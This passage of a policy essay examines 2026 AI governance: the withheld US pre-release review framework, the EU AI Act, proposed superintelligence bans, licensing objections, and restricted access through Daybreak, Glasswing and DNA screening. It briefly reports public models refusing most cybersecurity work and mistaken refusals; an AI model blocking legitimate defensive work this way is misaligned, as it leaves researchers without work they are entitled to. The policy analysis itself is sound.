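The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework in August and sued for it in September, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October, the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of these records, which lists the seven-page framework and a draft executive order. The government cites the draft order as the record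 covering its legal authority.

The other 28 are messages sent to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September, identifying partners "cleared for pre-release access" to a model. The first was sent the day before OpenAI's limited release. Officials were evidently approving individual users, whatever the framework formally requires. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by 6 November.

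The administration has meanwhile continued to favour cooperation. On 29 September, it announced another executive order and an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that six developers are part of the accord and that the government may let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards.

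Congress could replace all this with a public law, but had not done so by early December. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Another bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September.

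### What the European Commission can do

The European Union's AI Act does not require a licence for general-purpose models either, but its rules are compulsory. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training a model will take more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

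Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| | American order and framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Do developers have to come forward? | No | Yes, above the threshold |
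| Do they need permission before release? | Not officially | No |
| Dangers covered | Cyberattacks | Any large-scale risk, including biological weapons and loss of control |
| Can the public read the rules? | Only the order | Yes |
| Open-weight models | Exempt for now | Covered above the threshold |
| Power to stop a model | Export controls, as in June 2026 | Orders to restrict, withdraw or recall it |

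The European system is easier to check and covers more dangers, but it puts the burden of action on the Commission. A company can release a model after assessing it itself, and officials then have to find out whether the assessment was sound. The American government has much weaker law behind it but has actually delayed releases.

The Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Some lawyers argue that this puts incidents like the Hugging Face break-in outside the Commission's powers, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). The investigations that the Commission is reportedly preparing may settle the question.

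### Banning work before anyone can see the danger

A licence is useful only if somebody can meet its conditions. METR's reviews suggest that AI developers can't yet prove their leading models safe. If so, a licence that required this proof would in effect be a ban.

People who favour a ban would rather impose one openly and early. They argue that by the time the danger becomes visible, there may be too little time left to act, and people may already have copied the model.

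A ban can also make monitoring easier, as it did for CFC-11. Power meters are better at detecting a training run than at measuring its size. If all large runs were illegal, inspectors at a site with no permitted training would mostly need to find out whether training was happening.

#### The Sanders and Casar bill

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would ban superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) and any system with at least one of the "precursor" traits it lists. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

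In November, Casar said a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), was a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban might be easier to pass but harder to enforce, because research is harder to monitor than large training runs.

#### MIRI's international agreement

A national ban wouldn't bind other countries. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) therefore proposed a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress towards superintelligence until it could continue safely. People could go on using existing AI. The main rules would be:

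- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and developers must declare runs above 10²² and accept monitoring.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s must be at a declared, monitored site.
- Nobody may do research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

The training limit of 10²⁴ operations is strict, at about a twentieth of what OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4. The chip limit supports it, because 16 H100s would need about a year at full speed to reach it. But if methods improved tenfold each year, after two years the same chips could train in a year a model that would take 10²⁶ operations today. The hardware limits would therefore fail without the limits on research, which are the hardest part to verify.

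Scher and colleagues think the agreement would have been enough to prevent superintelligence if governments had adopted it when the paper was written. They accept that new methods could weaken it and that the political will doesn't exist yet.

#### When is a ban worth it?

A ban gives up certain benefits to avoid an uncertain harm, and it may fail. Ignoring any further harm that a failed ban might do, it is worth imposing if:

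*q* × *p* × *H* > *B*

Here *p* is the chance of the catastrophe without a ban, *q* is the chance that the ban would prevent it, *H* is the harm and *B* is the benefit given up. If *p* is 1% and *q* is 50%, the harm has to be more than 200 times the benefit to justify the ban. Many people would say human extinction easily meets that condition, but *q* might be close to zero if only law-abiding countries obeyed the ban. The Biological Weapons Convention banned a whole class of weapons but had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history while a party to it.

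The strongest case for a ban is therefore also a case for verification. It also favours banning work early, before much depends on it. Giving up mirror bacteria would mean losing some research, but halting advanced AI would affect a large industry and many people who hope it will lead to new medicines.

### Objections to licences and bans

#### Definitions go out of date

A rule has to describe what it covers, and changes in technology can make that description outdated. This has been a small problem for rules on nuclear reactors and a larger one for lists of dangerous pathogens. A Canadian team announced in 2018 that it had assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered from a company. The American list includes smallpox but not horsepox. In AI, any fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

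A regulator can revise the definition of dangerous work without waiting for a new law, as the NSA can with its threshold. It can also define danger by what a model can do, but the rule then depends on tests that may miss an ability.

A definition written broadly from the start can cover too many systems. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, which Reason published in November 2026, makes this objection to the bill. Supporters of a pause may not mind if a law covers some of the strongest existing systems, but a law that also covered ordinary ones would probably not last.

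#### Large companies gain

Applying for permission can be expensive. The American company NuScale says it spent more than $500 million developing its small reactor design and preparing it for the regulator, whose technical review took about three and a half years. An established company can bear this cost, and may even welcome it if smaller rivals can't. Just Security argues that Trump's order benefits the leading AI companies in another way, because they help decide who gets early access to new models.

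A law could put the heaviest duties on the largest developers, as the FRONTIER Act would, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This works as long as only large companies can build dangerous models. As the cost of building them falls, the exemption for small companies will start to cover dangerous work, and the regulator will have to choose between protecting those companies and controlling that work.

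The American framework handles this problem badly. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions. As a result, the companies least able to hire lawyers also know the least about the rules.

#### Nobody can check secret rules

Outsiders can't estimate a review's detection probability or false alarm rate if they don't know what it tests. When the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, it may have prevented serious harm or reacted to a false alarm, and the public can't tell which. Secrecy also makes abuse easier. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving its own party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other party.

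There is good reason to keep the test questions secret, because publishing them would show attackers which abilities to look for, and developers could train their models to pass. But this doesn't justify hiding the testing procedure. The nuclear regulator keeps details of plant security secret but publishes its safety rules.

*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), signed by 28 organisations from the left and right, asks for roughly this. It accepts that the government may need to withhold some portions, but calls for the standards, requirements and structure to be made public. The administration's position has, if anything, hardened. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the thresholds were classified but the framework wasn't. By the end of October, the government was citing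 national security to withhold the framework too.

American courts may eventually require more openness, because they are wary of rules that make people ask permission before publishing. It is unclear whether an AI model's weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licence for them should include free-speech protections either way.

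#### Developers abroad and open-weight models escape

A country can easily license its own companies, but the danger may come from elsewhere. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American limits on new models could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the White House framework also leaves out open-weight models, at least for now.

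This gap is serious because Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 followed Mythos by only about five months. A review that covers only closed American models can therefore delay public access to such an ability by a few months at most, unless it also slows foreign developers.

Supporters of the exemption say open models strengthen security because defenders can use and study them too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has made this argument, though his company sells the chips that run these models. Defenders do benefit, but that is a reason to weigh the help to defenders against the help to attackers for each model, which an automatic exemption prevents.

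Governments have some ways to reach foreign developers. The EU applies its rules to any company that offers a model in its market, wherever the company is based. This gives large firms a reason to comply, but does little about model files that anyone can download. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but argues that export controls can still work at the right points in the supply chain. Advanced chips are the obvious place to apply them. A treaty like MIRI's would have the widest reach, but only if China joined.

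#### Is licensing feasible or effective at all?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected licensing for AI in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They argued that the knowledge needed to build powerful models was already widespread and the cost was falling, so preventing unlicensed development would require worldwide enforcement that became more intrusive every year.

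They also thought licensing would be dangerous if it succeeded. If only a few companies had licences, thousands of products would depend on the same few models, and one flaw could affect them all. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they extended the argument to other attempts to keep AI in few hands, and recommended strengthening society's defences instead.

The first part of this argument has held up well. Open-weight models soon catch up with closed ones, so a licence can't permanently stop a dangerous ability from spreading. But it may not need to, because new abilities still tend to appear first at a handful of companies that a regulator can reach, since their data centres are enormous and visible. Licensing these companies would force them to look for dangers and disclose them while few people had the model.

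The point about shared flaws is also right, but it applies with or without licences, since the cost of training already limits the number of leading AI developers. A regulator could reduce the problem by licensing anyone who met the standard instead of limiting the number of licences.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how bad the worst outcome could be. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through society slowly enough for people to notice harm and adapt. For most harms, adapting is probably less burdensome than prevention, and licensing every model to prevent them would be excessive. Their expectation is much less reassuring about harms that people couldn't survive or reverse, because nobody would be able to adapt afterwards.

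## Does restricting access work, and what is the time it buys good for?

Restricted access limits who gets the results of dangerous work, while licensing limits who may do the work. The owner of a capability, material or finding shares it only with vetted users. Attackers then have to wait, steal it or develop their own, which gives defenders time to prepare. Restricted access also helps with monitoring, because requests leave a record and whoever handles them may notice a suspicious one.

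How much the gatekeeper can see depends on the form of restriction:

| Form | Gatekeeper | What the gatekeeper can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted users of an AI model | The developer | Who the user is, and usually what they ask the model to do | Whether the user's stated purpose is true, and any use of other models |
| Identity checks for cloud computing | The company renting out the chips | The customer's identity, payments and amount of computing | In most cases, what the customer is computing |
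| Screening of DNA orders | The company making the DNA | The sequence, the customer and the delivery address | Orders to other companies, and what happens after delivery |
| Export controls | A government | Licence applications naming the buyer and intended use | Smuggling and later resale |
| Withheld results | The discoverer or a journal | Who has asked for the details | Other people making the same discovery |

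### Vetted users and rented chips

OpenAI's Daybreak programme shows how a developer can give different users different levels of access to a model's cybersecurity abilities. The public gets models that refuse a lot of cybersecurity work. Approved defenders can use Daybreak Blue, which has fewer refusals for tasks such as reviewing code. Organisations with permission to test systems by attacking them can apply for Daybreak Red, which includes specialised models.

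OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports large differences between access tiers in how often models complied with a set of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% under public safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0% under Daybreak Red. Admission to Red is therefore the main barrier. OpenAI relies on identity checks, monitoring, limits on approved uses and signed legal statements. According to its help pages, approval isn't automatic, and customers may test only systems they own or have permission to test (OpenAI).

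Vetting gets harder as the list of users grows. Suppose each approved organisation has a 0.1% chance per year of misusing its access or having it stolen. With 200 organisations, the chance of at least one such case in a year is 18%. With 100,000, at least one case is practically certain. Anthropic had roughly 200 partners in its programme by June, but its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. A developer can at least cut off an abused account, which nobody can do with a downloaded model.

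Cloud companies could run identity checks like those banks make before opening an account. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report any who were training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025. Export controls restrict shipping advanced chips to China but have mostly let Chinese companies rent the same chips in other countries. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap.

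A government would learn most about large training runs from such checks, because few customers rent thousands of chips. It would learn much less about someone running a finished model on a handful of chips, which is all an attacker with an open-weight model needs.

### Screening DNA orders

Most laboratories that need a particular piece of DNA send the sequence to a company, which makes it and posts it back. Anyone who wants to build a virus from scratch has to get the DNA somewhere, so these companies are one of the few places where biology has a gate that someone can guard. Screening usually works as follows:

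1. Software compares the order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins.
2. A specialist examines any match, since harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones.
3. The company checks that the customer is real and has a legitimate reason to want the DNA.
4. If doubts remain, it refuses the order and may tell the authorities.

The members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, have agreed to screen every gene order. A common but rough estimate is that they make up about 80% of the world market, but an attacker needs only one careless supplier.

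Screening was still voluntary for American companies at the start of 2026. A 2024 policy told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill in early 2026 that would make screening compulsory. The European Commission had proposed a similar duty in December 2025, as part of a wider biotechnology law.

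In an FBI-approved test reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered lightly disguised pieces of the 1918 pandemic flu virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. Industry representatives replied that the orders came from a genuine biosecurity organisation, which a company might reasonably trust. The test is therefore stronger evidence of weak sequence checks than of weak customer checks. Companies also generally can't see one another's orders, and some laboratories now make DNA on their own machines, so no outside company checks the sequence.

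AI has added another gap in screening. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Wittmann's team withheld part of its data and methods, and asked an international nonprofit to decide who could see them. During the 2012 dispute over bird flu research, nobody had found a workable way to restrict access like this.

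### The AI restrictions of 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it to the public. The company thought the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026). Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*).

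In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations and predicted that many other AI companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 came out about three months later.

OpenAI ran Daybreak along similar lines, and at first both companies chose their own partners. In July, CNBC reported that the White House had started deciding which organisations could have new models, and its sources said future partners would need explicit government approval (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). A White House official denied this, saying decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The index of withheld records that emerged in October fits CNBC's account better, because it lists messages clearing individual partners for access.

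Anthropic reorganised its cyber access into three tiers in October. The top tier is for organisations that test the defences of systems such as power grids and bank transfers. Anthropic and the US government vet new applicants for this tier together (정, 2026, *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지*).

On 16 October, China published a draft list of 40 technologies to add to its export controls, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban some exports, including the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Foreign customers could therefore keep using a Chinese model that stayed on Chinese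 computers, where its developer could monitor their requests.

The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it would not affect open-weight models that people have downloaded. Later open-source releases would go through a simplified licensing process. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, so if China used this process to delay a release, it could lengthen the open-weight lag more than any American rule.

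The last case of the year concerned results instead of models. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries from their joint statement of 5 December on the weaknesses found in cryptography (Anthropic, 2026). They had consulted the government about what to disclose and when.

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the confusing week that led up to the statement. On Monday, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on newer encryption standards, which independent cryptographers called impractical. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency urged faster upgrades, while the government said in a separate statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was, and the price of Bitcoin plunged. Withholding a result keeps it from attackers, but it also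 stops most defenders from judging the danger for themselves.

### What did Glasswing's head start achieve?

Glasswing is the best test of what restricted access can achieve, because Anthropic publishes a record of the flaws its models find in open-source software. Many of the people who maintain this software are volunteers.

Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in November and found only 217 flaws marked as fixed (VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers (Poireault, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them.

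Anthropic's own summary gives a higher number of repairs, 629. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two and found that 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not the ledger marks it as fixed. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells data on security flaws and ended its review with an advertisement for its products. The higher figure is probably the better one, but it is still low. Openwall (2026), a security project, recorded the same summary in May, which makes it possible to see the trend:

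| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws with a released fix | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |

Between these dates, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers fixed about 100. At that rate of fixing, the remaining 4,458 would take nearly four years, even if Anthropic reported no more. By comparison, GLM-5.3 appeared about five months after Mythos Preview.

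The four-year figure is a rough projection. Anthropic sent many of the reports shortly before the November count, and some don't describe real flaws. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without that check. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 34 reports. They rejected 19, rated six as low severity and had not yet assessed the other nine.

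Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of one of the company's own findings, so the jump in duplicates from 2 to 1,670 in two months is weak evidence that outsiders are finding the same flaws. Garrity also noticed the jump, but took it as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first, which would be alarming because attackers could be finding them too.

#### Where the time goes

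Waiting for someone to check and repair each flaw seems to take up most of the time. Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw. That is well within the open-weight lag, though the average is too optimistic if it covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched. The queue for review is much longer. By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and people had reviewed only about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Some maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

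Companies that repair their own code do much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses using one of Anthropic's public models patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Glasswing as a whole found more than 129,000 flaws between April and July, but the ledger covers only open-source software, so outsiders can't tell how many of the flaws in other software the partners fixed.

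AI could also write repairs, which would shorten the queue of software flaws waiting to be fixed, but so far it looks unreliable for difficult flaws. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two models to repair six serious and complex flaws. The models rarely produced a complete repair that left the rest of the program unchanged, and often blocked only some of the routes an attacker could take. Six cases are a small sample, and newer models may do better.

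Even a released fix can help attackers until users install it, as the test of GLM-5.3 on Firefox showed. Defenders therefore benefit from the delay only if they can find a flaw, fix it and get the fix installed before attackers have a similar model.

Glasswing's head start was thus useful to large companies with their own security staff, but much less so to the volunteers whose software those companies depend on. Anthropic (2026) itself wrote in October that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

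We don't know how much harm the delay prevented. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding 442 publicly catalogued flaws, and it found evidence of exploitation for only 2 of them. That number could be low because the danger was exaggerated or because defenders fixed the flaws in time.

### Resilience or restriction?

Narayanan and Kapoor would not be surprised that the head start was short. They favour resilience, meaning defences that limit the harm no matter who has the technology. One reason is that an AI model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A request for a fraudulent email may look like a request for a marketing email, so email filters are a better place to stop the fraud. Such defences also work against attackers who use a foreign or open-weight model.

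Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, took a position between resilience and restriction in an essay published in April 2025. She observed that a new AI ability is expensive at first, so only a few developers have it, and then becomes cheap enough for almost anyone. Trying to stop this spread would take increasingly intrusive controls. But the gap before wide availability, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", gives society time to prepare, if people use it.

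Toner's argument makes restriction and resilience partners, since slightly longer restriction gives defenders slightly more time. Defenders of stricter controls reply that some harms have no defence that could be ready in time. The disagreement largely comes down to one subtraction:

period of exposure = time to put defences in place − time until attackers have the capability

A temporary restriction is enough if defences will be ready by the time attackers have the capability. If defences would take ten years and attackers will have the capability in one, a few extra months make little difference. The gap between these two times varies a great deal between fields.

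#### Software

The case for resilience is strongest in cybersecurity, because defenders can use the same models as attackers and can send a fix to millions of computers at almost no cost. Restricting access to a model for a few months lets the largest software makers use it first to fix flaws, which helps everyone who uses their products.

But the repair figures are evidence that resilience doesn't happen by itself. The delay was long enough to find far more flaws than people could fix, so a longer delay would have achieved little without more people to check and repair them. Paying maintainers would probably have done more for open-source software than another month of restricted access. Systems that owners can't easily update, such as old control equipment in power and water plants, could stay exposed for many years.

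#### Biology

Defenders can't patch human immune systems remotely, as they can software. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators approved the first widely tested vaccines about eleven months later, far faster than usual. Governments and vaccine developers have since set a goal of 100 days. If infections kept doubling every five days, they would grow about a millionfold in that time.

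Some defences against biological threats, such as good masks and cleaner indoor air, don't depend on knowing the pathogen. Governments could prepare them in advance, but equipping enough buildings would take years. Nobody knows whether any defence would be adequate against mirror bacteria, so the safest course is for nobody to make them.

The case for restriction is therefore stronger in biology than in software. DNA screening is especially attractive because it works whichever AI model an attacker has used, so it need not fail as soon as an open-weight model catches up. It also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for defences that don't depend on controlling AI. Restricting the information AI models give about pathogens is harder to assess, because beginners with mid-2025 models did not do significantly better in the laboratory. Such restrictions seem a sensible precaution until there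 is better evidence, as long as working biologists can still get access.

#### Cryptography

A defence against the weaknesses found in 2026 already exists. The US standards agency published its first finished standards for quantum-resistant cryptography in August 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI say their findings don't affect those standards. But switching the world's computers to them is slow. The US government had been aiming to move most of its systems by 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, but they have more money and skilled staff than most organisations.

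Withholding details harms defenders less here than it would in ordinary software. A software maintainer has to know where a flaw is to repair it, but a bank can adopt the new standards without knowing how the old ones fail.

Nobody knows how much time this buys, since others may be close to the same discoveries. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser has argued that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from finding the same things. If the weaknesses affect encryption as well as digital signatures, delay can't protect messages that have already been intercepted, because anyone who stored them could read them after learning the method. The new standards might also have weaknesses, though Monday's attack on them was only theoretical.

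### Who pays for restricted access?

The restrictions keep out many defenders. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public models block most cybersecurity work and that the company is trying to reduce mistaken refusals. A researcher without an employer can apply for Daybreak Blue but not for Daybreak Red, the tier that includes the specialised models. Excluding them is a serious loss, because independent researchers have long found flaws that companies missed in their own products.

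Several of Glasswing's launch partners are among the world's largest companies, and they used the model for months while their smaller competitors couldn't buy it. Giving large companies access first is defensible because a flaw in Microsoft's software affects far more people than one in a start-up's. But volunteer maintainers received much of the extra work. Cornelißen reports that curl now accepts reports of low and medium severity flaws only in public, because so many were arriving. Attackers can therefore read about those flaws before anyone has fixed them.

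Other countries depend on American decisions for access. Glasswing has partners in more than 15 countries, but when the US government lifted its export controls on Mythos 5, Anthropic restored access for a group of American organisations (Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*). Hospitals and power companies elsewhere run much of the same software and face the same attackers.

Restrictions can also shut out people whose job is to detect danger. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September the White House asked both companies not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. A senior American official said this had been the policy for every new leading model. The institute had often tested models before release, and its measurements are among the best evidence on how quickly open-weight models catch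 up. Excluding the institute did little to keep the models from attackers, since both companies released them publicly on 22 September, but it removed an independent check before the launch.
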